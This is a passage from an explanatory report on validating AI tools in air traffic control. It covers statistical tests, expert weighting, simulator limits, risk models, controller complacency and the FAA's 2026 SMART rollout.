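Lau notes that simulator studies usually need more than ten data points per condition to detect even medium-sized effects, and that tests of equivalence typically need more. In this example, a study of twelve controllers would fail nearly 40% of the time to show that any fall in awareness was less than 0.3, even if the AI had no effect. If awareness fell by 0.1, the team would need about 40 controllers for an 80% chance of showing that the fall was less than 0.3.

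Experts still have to choose the 0.3 margin. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2022), in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems*, argue that practical significance depends on expert judgement as well as calculation, and that in some work saving a single minute matters immensely. The experts should set the margin before the runs and explain what a fall of that size would mean, for example one more missed conflict in a given number of probes. Otherwise the team could pass by choosing 0.4 instead.

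### Updating what experts expected

Experts usually know something before the study begins, and a team can include that knowledge in the calculation. Suppose they expect controllers to catch 90% of wrong advisories, and the team gives this view the weight of 10 cases. It then counts as 9 imaginary catches and 1 miss. Controllers actually caught 14 of 20, so the combined estimate is

(9 + 14) / (10 + 20) = 77%.

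A flat prior, which treats every catch rate as equally likely beforehand, is equivalent to adding one catch and one miss to the data. The estimated catch rate is then (1 + 14) / (2 + 20) = 68%. The AI meets the 75% criterion with the experts' prior but not with the flat one.

| Weight of the experts' view | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|
| None (flat prior) | 68% |
| 5 cases | 74% |
| 10 cases | 77% |
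| 20 cases | 80% |
| 100 cases | 87% |

The argument for this method is that studies with few participants need to use all the good information they have, and that its assumptions are explicit. Experts who reach a verdict by discussion also rely on their prior expectations, but nobody can see how much. The drawback is that optimistic experts can cause a weak system to pass. The 77% is also uncertain, since the same calculation gives a 39% chance that the true rate is below 75%.

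Whoever sets the weight may therefore decide the verdict. The developer has an interest in a high weight, and experts tend to be too sure of their estimates. An independent assessor or the authority should therefore set it before the runs, based on where the 90% came from. A weight of 10 is modest if the 90% came from 200 recorded cases with a similar tool, but generous if the experts had only heard the AI described. The team should also publish the result with a flat prior. If the verdict changes, as it does here, the study is inconclusive and the team needs more data.

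A large gap between expectation and result should also be investigated. Suppose experts expect controllers to catch 90% of wrong advisories, but the controllers miss six out of 20 in the simulation. If the 90% figure were right, they would miss at least that many only about 1% of the time. The experts have probably misunderstood something about the AI or the people using it, and finding out what may be more useful than averaging the two figures.

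### Giving better experts more weight

The 90% may itself be an average of several experts' views. In the 1980s and 1990s, Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts shown to judge their own uncertainty well. Analysts first ask the experts "seed questions" to which only the analysts know the answers. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used this method, with seed questions based on past changes in food prices, to combine experts' forecasts of future changes.

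For air traffic control, a seed question might be how many of 50 wrong readbacks controllers caught in an earlier set of simulations. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, such that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low one, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's true answers should fall into the four ranges in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions:

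| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Anna | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

To get the score, the analysts measure how far the observed shares *s* are from the expected shares *p*:

I = Σ s ln(s/p).

They multiply I by twice the number of questions and use a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Anna's results are consistent with perfect calibration, but Ben's are not, because six of the ten correct answers fell outside Ben's ranges, which should have contained nine.

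The analysts also score how informative the answers are, since anyone can capture the true values by giving very wide ranges. Suppose Ben scores 2 for information and Anna scores 1, because his ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, which gives Anna 99% of the total weight. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains that analysts can also set a threshold and exclude experts who fall below it.

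Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institution scored better than their students on technical questions. It also discusses a comparison, across 45 studies, of Cooke's weights with equal weights and with relying on the best expert alone. That comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which may have favoured Cooke's method. A fairer test would use different questions for each step.

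Ten questions may also be too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites critics who think so, and who calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Overlapping questions also provide less evidence than unrelated ones. If five of the ten concern the same simulation exercise, an expert who misunderstands that exercise may get all five wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this overlap.

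For AI, finding relevant seed questions may be harder than finding enough of them. An instructor who can predict how often today's controllers miss a readback may not be able to predict how often they will accept bad advice from software. Seed questions from earlier trials of the same AI would be better, if any exist. With five instructors and ten questions about manual control, it is probably safer to weight the instructors' estimates equally and discuss why they differ.

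### When the log and the experts disagree

| | Experts satisfied | Experts worried |
|---|---|---|
| Log meets the criteria | The system may be adequate, or the scenarios may have been too easy | Aircraft may have stayed apart by luck, or experts may dislike an unfamiliar method |
| Log misses the criteria | The criterion or the recording may be wrong, or experts may have missed the event | The design or the training is probably at fault, unless the simulator caused the problem |

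When the logged measures and the expert ratings are both favourable, the team should check that they could have been unfavourable. If nobody struggled in any scenario, or the experts saw the log before giving their ratings, the agreement means little, and the team should next run a harder scenario.

If the experts are worried but the objective measures show no problem, the experts can point to the clearance that troubles them. The team can then rerun the traffic from that moment in fast-time simulation, with stronger wind or slower pilot responses. If aircraft lose separation in many of the reruns, the experts were right and the team needs a measure that detects such clearances. If separation holds, the team can ask whether a human would still find it hard to follow the AI's method or take over.

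When the log shows a problem but the experts were satisfied, the team should replay the event, because either the log or the experts can be wrong, as happened in the FAA's 1997 study. If the replay confirms the problem, the experts' other ratings become doubtful too. If the criterion that flagged the event was wrong, the team can correct it for the next study but shouldn't use the corrected version to pass the current one.

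When expert judgement and objective measures agree that a result is bad, the team still has to find the cause. O'Hara and colleagues distinguish between a fault in the design, an effect of the test itself and a sample too small to give a reliable estimate. If the test is at fault, the team has to fix the method and repeat the runs. If the sample is too small, it has to collect more data. If the design is at fault, it has to find out whether the problem is in the division of work between people and automation, the staffing, the training or the interface.

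Participants at the NEA workshop suggested choosing a third measure beforehand for cases where two others disagree. For example, probe answers might explain why a controller corrected the planted conflict late but reported a low workload.

### When the same experts do everything

Combining different kinds of evidence helps only if one kind can reveal errors in another. Suppose an instructor called David helps to choose the planted conflict and the 120-second limit. He then takes part in the simulation, corrects the conflict in 60 seconds and rates the AI highly. The study now has an expert criterion, an objective result that meets it and a favourable expert rating, but all three depend on David. He knew about the conflict in advance, and if he wrongly believes that outdated wind data is the AI's only serious weakness, all three reflect that mistake.

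Other circular combinations are harder to spot:

- Raters see the log before they score a run, so their scores partly repeat it.
- The experts who expected a 90% catch rate also decide which doubtful responses count as catches, so their optimism enters the calculation twice.
- Developers build an AI from the decisions or advice of a group of controllers, and the same group judges it. Their approval may show only that the AI resembles them.

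Collecting experts' independent ratings before they see the log can prevent some of this. The experts can then meet in a panel like Skraaning's to reach a verdict using all the evidence.

It is harder to separate the people who develop a system from those who evaluate it. O'Hara and colleagues warn that participants may hesitate to criticise a system when its designers are running the test. They recommend that, where possible, neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them should know the details of the scenario. Hoffman and colleagues, however, want expert operators on the evaluation team and recommend involving practitioners from the start of development. Both sets of advice can be followed if the operators who helped develop the system explain the results and others judge them.

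The number of available experts often limits what a validation can do. In one validation of new turbine controls for a nuclear plant, Idaho National Laboratory had two supervisors and two reactor operators with whom to measure task performance, awareness and workload and collect expert observations. *A graded approach to the human factors validation* (Joe and Hanes, 2019) lists evaluator independence among the difficult questions for projects that modernise existing control rooms. A project with ten controllers might ask two to write the scenarios, six to take part and two from another centre to rate the runs. If some people must do several of these jobs, the team should say so and treat the criteria they set, their performance and their ratings as one source of evidence.

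### What the US National Academies advised

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee's report written largely with the Air Force in mind, recommends assessing teams of people and AI by looking at individual cognition, teamwork and results. The committee considers the extensively studied measures of workload and situational awareness still relevant, but is more cautious about newer measures of trust, explanation quality and people's ideas of how the AI works. Researchers have produced many competing versions of these newer measures, and the committee calls for work to establish which are reliable and valid, and ideally to agree on a common set.

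This is a good reason for a validation team to treat ratings of trust and understanding as diagnostic. The team can still set a pass/fail criterion for how many wrong advisories people reject, which doesn't depend on any of these scales.

The committee also warns that people with an AI can perform worse than people without one, so a study should include runs without it. It wants teams to test the AI at and beyond the limits of its competence. One common measure in these tests is how long people take to recover control. The committee also wants users to test software updates before release, particularly those that change how people interact with the system. A verdict therefore applies to the version the controllers used, and the team needs a rule for deciding which changes require new runs.

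Guidance from 2026 deals more directly with how to combine results. Moens and colleagues advise keeping the three levels of awareness separate, which is also a reason not to put a single awareness score into a weighted total. A separate result for each hazard would let an applicant answer EASA's question about how the evidence connects to the safety assessment, which a weighted score of 86 alone would not.

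## What the simulator leaves open

Suppose the team improves the AI from the last example and it then meets every criterion. Twelve controllers each supervise it for three hours, no aircraft lose separation and the instructors approve. The team still has only 36 hours of traffic, handled by volunteers who first saw the tool that week. Accidents are far too rare to show up in 36 hours, other controllers may work differently, and the people and the software will change once the system is in service.

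### What 36 clean hours can prove

If losses of separation happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

The 95% upper bound is the loss rate at which seeing no losses of separation would be only 5% likely. For a rate λ over T hours, solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, so the bound is about 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 36 hours it is 3/36 = 0.083 per hour, so a record with no losses is compatible with one loss every 12 hours. In DLR's 2023 study, which kept traffic at or below 80% of declared capacity, single controllers had no losses in about 11 hours of analysed traffic. That gives a bound of 0.27 per hour, or about one loss every 3.7 hours.

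It is much harder to show that accidents are rare enough. A target level of safety is the highest accident rate that a system may have. *Accelerated Risk Analysis in ATM* (Meyer, Gaunitz and Fricke, 2014) cites a maximum of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per operating hour, or about one in 65 million hours. To demonstrate this directly, a team would need 3/(1.55 × 10⁻⁸), or roughly 190 million hours, without an accident. One simulator running day and night would take about 22,000 years. If the target counts each aircraft's hours separately, simulating a sector with 15 aircraft for one hour adds 15 hours to the total, but the team would still need about 13 million hours of simulation. Meyer and colleagues say most studies with experts run for a few hundred hours at best.

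For a stricter target of one accident in a billion hours, they calculate that 1.5 billion accident-free hours would give 95% confidence, half the 3 billion that the rule of three requires. They seem to count a system as unsafe only if its accident rate is twice the target, and ruling out that higher rate takes half as many hours.

### Calculating what nobody can observe

A risk model breaks an accident into a chain of events and multiplies their probabilities. For an AI that issues clearances, the chain might look like this, with invented figures:

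| Event | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| The AI issues a clearance that puts two aircraft on course for a collision | Once per 1,000 hours |
| The controller doesn't correct it in time | 1 in 10 |
| The conflict alert on the ground comes too late | 1 in 20 |
| The collision-avoidance equipment on board doesn't keep the aircraft apart | 1 in 20 |
| The aircraft hit each other instead of narrowly missing | 1 in 100 |

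The result is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, about a sixth of the target. Nobody could measure that rate directly, but some of the events in the chain are common enough to study. Developers can estimate how often the AI errs by running it through thousands of hours of recorded traffic, and they can plant errors in a real-time simulation to see how often controllers miss them.

The result is only as accurate as these estimates. If 11 of 12 controllers correct a planted error, the best estimate of the miss rate is 1 in 12, but the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 3. Using that bound raises the result to about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is still below the target.

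The assumption that the events are independent can matter more. In the earlier wind example, the alert used the same outdated forecast as the AI. If most of the AI's dangerous clearances come from bad wind data, the alert will nearly always fail when the controller needs it. Raising the alert's failure probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1 gives 5 × 10⁻⁸, three times the target. The model also leaves out any failure that nobody thought of. Meyer and colleagues consider it extremely hard to check all the assumptions for a new design, because current operations usually provide no direct evidence about that design.

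A team can shorten the test by counting a precursor and multiplying by how often it ends in an accident. Meyer and colleagues cite a ratio of one runway collision to 100 runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. With that ratio, a team could demonstrate the target with 1.9 million hours without an incursion instead of 190 million without a collision. But, as with losses of separation, new automation may change the ratio.

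### Making errors happen sooner

Engineers have a similar problem with parts that last for decades. In accelerated life testing, they apply extra heat or strain so that a part fails within weeks, repeat the test at several levels of stress, and extrapolate to normal use. Meyer and colleagues tried this idea on people, using time pressure as the stress.

Three transport engineering students, each with 10 hours of training, controlled simulated traffic at Frankfurt airport at twice real speed. They combined the jobs of ground and tower controller while competing with a software agent that handled the same traffic. The agent took either 20 or 30 seconds per clearance. An on-screen clock showed the student's lead, and when the lead ran out, an unpleasant alarm sounded and the student got two extra aircraft.

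All three students caused more runway incursions per take-off clearance when the agent was faster. This suggests researchers can raise the error rate on purpose, although the students also made fewer errors as they gained practice. Two of them tended to work faster under pressure, while the third did not.

Estimating an accident rate from there requires a curve relating pressure to accidents, which Meyer and colleagues acknowledge nobody has for this kind of work. It also requires pressure to make every relevant kind of error more likely by a known factor. The gain may be modest too. Earlier research they cite found 14 times as many errors under time pressure. If accidents increased by the same factor, the team would still need about 14 million hours, down from 190 million. The method also works least well on the people it is meant for, because good controllers are hard to unsettle.

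Time pressure could even make an AI's supervisor more alert, when the main danger is that her attention drifts in quiet periods.

### Who takes part

The rule of three assumes that each hour is independent evidence, but the 36 hours came from only 12 people. Suppose one controller in 20 would trust the AI enough to stop checking it. A random group of 12 would have a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of including no such controller, however many hours they worked. Volunteers are also not a random group. Controllers who give up several days to try new automation may be keener on it than their colleagues, or more worried about it. Inviting controllers at random from the duty roster would help, though some could still decline.

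Short training can distort the results in both directions. After a day with a new tool, people still make beginners' mistakes that would disappear within weeks. They also haven't had time to develop bad habits, such as accepting routine advice without reading it. A team can reduce beginners' mistakes by training people until their performance stops improving, but bad habits may take months to appear.

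Participants also bring habits from their current work. These make experts valuable, because they notice what an outsider would miss, but they can hide what a new tool is able to do. At TU Delft, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2023), in *On the Appropriate Participant Expertise for Display Evaluation Studies*, suggest deciding step by step whether a study needs experts. They use the decision ladder, a model by the engineer Jens Rasmussen that divides a task into mental steps. Applied to air traffic control, their analysis looks roughly like this:

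| Step | How much expertise matters |
|---|---|
| Noticing that something needs attention | Probably little, because modern displays are clear |
| Gathering information | Experts are faster on a familiar screen, but quickly lose this advantage if the layout changes |
| Understanding the situation | A lot in realistic traffic, where experts see flows and groups instead of single flights |
| Comparing the situation with the goal | Experts have a clearer goal, and may ignore a tool that promotes a different one |
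| Reconsidering the goal, for example when a runway closes | Experts are essential |
| Choosing an action and a procedure | Novices need training, while experts may reject unfamiliar solutions |
| Carrying out the action | Seldom much, once people have practised |

Novices can take part in early tests of a concept that is new to everyone, such as a display on which controllers edit an aircraft's whole planned path, including its timing, instead of issuing one instruction at a time. Because the software highlights future conflicts and shows which changes would solve them, much of a controller's present skill becomes less relevant. Experts would probably still be better at judging whether an aircraft could fly the new path.

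A "solution space" display shows the combinations of speed and heading that would keep an aircraft clear of surrounding traffic. In an experiment that van Paassen and colleagues review, novices, people with intermediate skill and expert controllers all did better with it. But the experts worked out their own solutions first and used the display only to confirm them. The others relied on it for guidance, and sometimes chose solutions with smaller safety margins than the experts would have considered.

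A team that tested only novices might conclude that the display guides people's decisions and reduces their margins, though neither was true of the experts. Testing only experts might miss how the next generation will use the display, since trainees who learn with it may never develop the habit of finding their own solution first. That habit is crucial when an AI recommends clearances, because someone who already has a plan can compare the advice with it and notice when the advice is odd.

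### Predicting experts from students

In *A Novel Approach Using Non-Experts and Transformation Models*, Stranger, Judmaier and colleagues (2024) tried to correct statistically for the difference between novices and experts. Eight controllers from an Austrian airport and 20 students guided simulated traffic into Frankfurt by voice. Each person worked for 20 minutes with a flat view from above and 20 minutes with a three-dimensional view. They also answered 75 questions about their personality and working style, such as whether they love rituals, and took two short concentration tests.

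The researchers described each controller as a weighted mixture of 19 students (one had incomplete data). They chose the weights that best reproduced the controller's questionnaire responses and results with the flat view. They then applied the same weights to the students' results with the three-dimensional view to predict the controllers' results with that view. On average across the controllers, most predictions were within 10% of the true value and all were within 30%.

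These figures are less impressive than they sound. Each error is expressed as a percentage of the whole range of results, so one unusually good or bad participant widens the range and makes every error look smaller. Only three measures differed significantly between the two views, so predicting that controllers would do as well as before might have worked for many of the others. Stranger and colleagues report no comparison with that prediction. Their figure of 54.8% of variance explained measures only how well the model fitted the data used to choose its weights, and most of those data were questionnaire answers.

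The method also assumes that students and controllers respond to a new design in related ways. The solution-space experiment shows how this can fail. Experts ignored the tool's guidance and students followed it, a difference that can't be predicted from weights measured on a task without the tool. Stranger and colleagues recommend using experts at important stages and for the final validation. Until then, testing with students is a reasonable and inexpensive way to find confusing displays.

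### When a person plays the automation

Developers can also save money by testing with real controllers before the software exists, with a hidden person standing in for it, as CODA did in its Wizard of Oz trials in Madrid. The University of York's *How can we assure the safety of automated decision-making tools* describes a project to find out whether testing this early could make validation cheaper, since full simulations need special facilities and skilled staff. The researchers interviewed controllers about their work, turned the findings into requirements and held workshops on situations users might face. They planned to try paper and digital prototypes with controllers in a university laboratory. The project page gives no results.

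The approach works well for studying the interface and the division of work. If controllers can't tell whether the "automation" has accepted a flight, the developers have found a hazard before writing any code. But the person playing the automation has common sense, so he won't send two aircraft to the same level because a data field was empty, and he may quietly correct an instruction that software would follow literally.

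In Wizard of Oz testing, a script can make the person playing the software act less sensibly. The researchers might tell him to use a standard descent rate for every aircraft, even an obviously slow one, and to wait exactly four seconds before each answer. Controllers would then face a realistic mistake, but only one the researchers already knew about. The test can't show how often the real software will make that mistake, or what other mistakes it will make.

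### What changes over months

If a controller starts with no opinion of the AI and its first 40 recommendations are right, a flat prior gives a 1 in 42 chance that the next one is wrong. After 5,000 correct recommendations, the chance is about 1 in 5,000. She would naturally check less, and usually this would do no harm. But when the AI finally makes a serious mistake, she may accept it without checking. A three-day study measures her behaviour after the first 40 recommendations, so it leaves open how she would behave after 5,000.

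A few false alarms in the first month may also lead everyone in a control room to distrust and ignore a useful warning, and newcomers may copy their colleagues without testing the warning themselves. A simulation in which volunteers work separately can't show how this distrust spreads.

Skill changes more slowly. The controllers in MAHALO had almost 20 years of experience on average. If an AI had failed, they could have relied on thousands of hours of practice separating aircraft by hand. After five years of supervising an AI, the same controllers may be slower at this, and colleagues trained alongside the AI may never have had that much practice. Today's validation studies therefore probably test supervisors when their manual skills are strongest.

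Teams could measure some effects of long-term use by bringing the same controllers back to the simulator after three, six and twelve months with the system. At each visit, the controllers could work one run by hand and supervise the system in another, with an error planted late in the run. Teams would need a new error each time, since people remember the old one. Suppose 11 of 12 controllers catch the error at first and only 7 do after a year. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but it would be a good reason to test more controllers and schedule regular practice by hand.

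### When the software changes

The AI may change faster than the controllers who use it. If its developers retrain it six months after validation, for example, they can run both versions through 10,000 recorded traffic situations and compare the recommendations. If the recommendations differ in 300 situations, experts can examine those and decide whether controllers need new simulator runs or just a briefing.

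Even if none of 10,000 recommendations differs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 differences per 10,000. In a service that makes 50,000 recommendations a day, that would be up to 15 differences a day. Real traffic may also include situations missing from the recordings.

Improving the tool can also cause problems if controllers still act on what they learned from the old version. If the retrained tool no longer assumes a standard descent rate, controllers who learned to reject its advice about slow aircraft may keep rejecting it, even though it is now good. If retraining has created a new weakness with fast climbs, their experience will lead them to be less vigilant there. Comparing the two versions can show what has changed in the software, but checking whether controllers' understanding has kept up requires testing with the controllers themselves.

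### SMART in the United States

The FAA has introduced an AI tool nationwide while members of Congress are still asking how the agency validated it. The tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), helps plan traffic but does not separate aircraft. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to identify congestion before it develops. Air Space Intelligence holds the $875 million, 12-year contract.

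Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that handle the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

Because so many people stand between the software and the aircraft, a bad recommendation is less immediately dangerous than a bad clearance. It could still send too much traffic into a sector, and the controllers there would have to handle that traffic without having seen the recommendation. A simulation of SMART would therefore need planners and local managers as well as controllers.

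The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington and Baltimore. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* that SMART started in "a limited mode". FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford called SMART "transformational" and said better tools would lead to much better decisions (The Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*). In early October, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who had been sceptical, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries.

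On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the government in a letter to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no efforts to train staff. Several sources had told them that front-line workers heard about the launch only days ahead, or not at all. The lawmakers also worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, especially among overworked staff.

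A validation team should be able to answer many of their questions. They asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with poor data and during outages, whether staff can override its recommendations, and whether anyone records the overrides. They understood that the FAA would evaluate the tool for 90 days before expanding it, and asked what results would count as success.

The FAA announced the expansion to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, 50 days after the launch. The agency said 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel each. Ryan and Pope both note that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training, and neither describes any simulation with controllers before the launch. The FAA may have run such tests without publishing them, so the public record does not show whether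 controllers tried the tool first.

The savings are evidence that the tool can be useful, but they are little evidence that it is safe. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the problem rate at one in 60. The averages also don't show how many recommendations managers rejected, or whether the rerouted flights made other sectors busier.

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop. There is no evidence that SMART was involved, although the timing raised suspicions. The FAA ruled the tool out, noting that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. In early December, Bedford told a House committee that the cause was a faulty fibre-optic line in Arkansas combined with the installation of a router, according to Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas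 Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had yet to receive "any substantive information proving the system was properly validated" before the expansion. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they asked what data the FAA had used and how operations would continue if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout, and asked for an answer by 30 November. They had already requested an audit in October.

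### Shadow operation and monitoring in service

After simulator trials and before full use, a provider can run a tool in shadow operation. The tool receives live data and produces recommendations, but controllers don't act on them and handle the traffic as usual. Researchers then compare the recommendations with what the controllers did and with what happened next.

Shadow operation exposes the software to things that scriptwriters leave out, such as missing flight plans, odd weather and pilots who change their minds. It also collects hours quickly, since ten sectors, each open 16 hours a day, provide 28,800 hours in 180 days. If the tool never recommends a clearance that would cause a collision course in that time, the upper bound on the rate of such recommendations is about one in 9,600 hours. That would strongly support the first figure in the risk model above, which assumed one in 1,000.

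In shadow operation, the controllers' actions keep changing the traffic. If the tool recommends a left turn and the controller turns the aircraft right, nobody sees what the left turn would have led to. Researchers can estimate it in fast-time simulation, but the estimate depends on the simulation's assumptions. Not every difference between the tool and the controller is a mistake by the tool, either. And because nobody relies on the recommendations, shadow operation provides no evidence about whether controllers would become complacent or how well they would take over after a failure.

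Only monitoring in service can show how people behave when they depend on the tool every day. A provider could track how often controllers accept advice, how long they look at it first and how often they reverse it later. If the typical time before acceptance falls from eight seconds to one, controllers may have become skilled at judging the advice or stopped reading it. A simulator run with a planted error could help determine which.

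Counting incidents is a slower way to detect problems. Suppose a control centre normally has 10 losses of separation a year and has 15 in the first year with the AI. Chance alone would produce 15 or more in about 8% of years, so the provider couldn't be sure anything had changed. By then, passengers would have been exposed to the risk for a year. The provider should therefore decide before launch which results would make it restrict the tool or switch it off. It should also start in a few sectors where controllers can easily go back to working without the tool.

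The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) holds that the controller must remain the key element of the system. Its automation policy is to oppose any increase in controllers' total workload until there is proof that people and automation together can handle it safely in both normal and abnormal situations. A simulator can provide that proof for abnormal situations.

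IFATCA also argues that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they had no way of checking. Employers and courts may see individual cases differently, but the principle matters for monitoring because a controller who expects to be blamed for accepting bad advice has a reason not to report it. The provider may then learn of the AI's mistakes only when one causes an incident.
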